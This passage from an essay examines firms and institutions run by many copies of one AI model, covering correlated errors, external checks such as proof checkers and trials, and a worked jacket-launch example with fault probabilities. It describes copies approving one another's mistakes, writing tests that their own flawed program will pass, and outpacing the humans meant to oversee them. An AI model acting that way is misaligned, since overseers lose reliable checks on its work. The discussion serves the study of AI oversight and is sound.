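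Anthropic reported more success with procedures. It required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before answering a customer, which made its quotes higher and more realistic. A separate agent for designing merchandise also helped, perhaps because its job differed clearly from the shopkeeper's. The experiment had no control group and changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. It also did not test a manager running on a different model, which might have been just as lenient.

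### Checks that do not rely on a reviewer's judgement

Because copies tend to approve one another's systematic errors, Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends adding different methods, such as human review and rule-based checks. It also suggests treating unanimity as a possible warning sign when a question is new or ambiguous. The second suggestion is sensible, but copies that share a blind spot may not recognize that a question is new.

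An external check can substitute for a reviewer that isn't a copy if its result doesn't depend on the copies' judgment. A proof checker, for example, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so it will reject an invalid step even if a thousand copies accept it. A laboratory test can also show that a conclusion is wrong when every copy accepts it.

If copies of one model all misread a customer's request, they can write a program that fits their misreading, along with tests that the program will pass. They can also write a correct formal proof of the wrong statement. The customer or someone else outside the group needs to confirm what the test or proof is supposed to establish.

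External checks also need a person or copy responsible for running them, even if they do not need a diverse panel. The programmers on the sepsis task had patient records and could have run the finished program on them, but in many teams nobody saw the results.

Patel accepted that his automated firm would need an outside measure of success, which in a market comes from profits and losses. He called this a "slower but unbiased outer feedback loop". This feedback works best when a firm can survive its mistakes and learn from them, and it may come too late for a customer injured by a faulty product. Competition would also be a weaker check if rival firms ran on the same model and made the same mistakes. Patel also noted that shareholders would know far less than the AI managers they were supposed to control.

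Shulman's uniform bureaucracy and police force could not use profits to detect their mistakes, so they would depend more on courts, elections or a free press. He proposed that two states that distrusted each other verify compliance with a treaty using joint teams of copies from both sides, each able to alert the outside world on its own. He intended this to protect against betrayal, but copies of two different emulations might also catch some of each other's errors.

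### A product launch

Suppose a clothing company plans to sell 50,000 battery-heated jackets before winter. A human board owns the company, but copies of one model do all the work. All the copies share the goal of a successful launch, but the plan has five flaws.

| Stage | Flaw | What could catch it | Cost in coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costing | The finance copy counts one battery per jacket, but each jacket has two | Two other copies that redo the calculation without seeing the first answer | Almost none |
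| Gathering facts | Only the customer-service copy knows that the jacket's charger overheated in an older product | A list of relevant facts from every department before anyone makes a recommendation | Some delay, and copies that start with different opinions |
| Assigning responsibility | Every copy reads the complaints and leaves them to another department | A safety lead with the power to postpone the launch | One copy can block a plan that all the others support |
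| Testing | No copy expects customers to machine-wash the jacket, which damages the wiring | A trial with 500 customers | Several weeks' delay, and a result that may overrule the whole organization |
| Selling | One jacket in 5,000 has a battery that catches fire | Sales in batches, with a rule for when to stop | The company cannot commit fully to its plan |

The first two checks leave the company nearly as united as before. The copies can agree that each jacket has two batteries once they compare their calculations. After they have all read the complaints, they may still disagree about how serious the problems are, but they will be arguing about the evidence and not their departments' budgets.

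The safety lead costs the company more because it will sometimes be wrong. If it postpones one sound launch in ten, the company needlessly misses part of the winter season. The company could reduce that loss by requiring the lead to name a test that would settle its objection, instead of letting it block the launch indefinitely.

Adding more copies would not reveal the washing problem if they all assumed that customers follow the label. A human company might have discovered it by luck if one of its managers had ruined a similar jacket at home. The company of copies has to run a trial to get that experience.

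Even a trial can miss a rare fault. If washing causes a visible fault in one jacket in 200, a trial of 500 jackets has a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one faulty jacket. The battery fault affects only one jacket in 5,000, so the same trial has less than a 10 per cent chance of producing it, although selling all 50,000 jackets would cause about ten fires. Selling 5,000 first would give a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one fire before the rest went on sale, but the fire might hurt somebody. A laboratory could find the fault more safely by deliberately overheating the batteries, if someone thinks to ask for the test.

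If the copies are all confident in the jacket, they have little reason to request the trial or the laboratory test, and the safety lead may be as confident as the rest. So the board should require both for every new product, even if no copy has raised a doubt.
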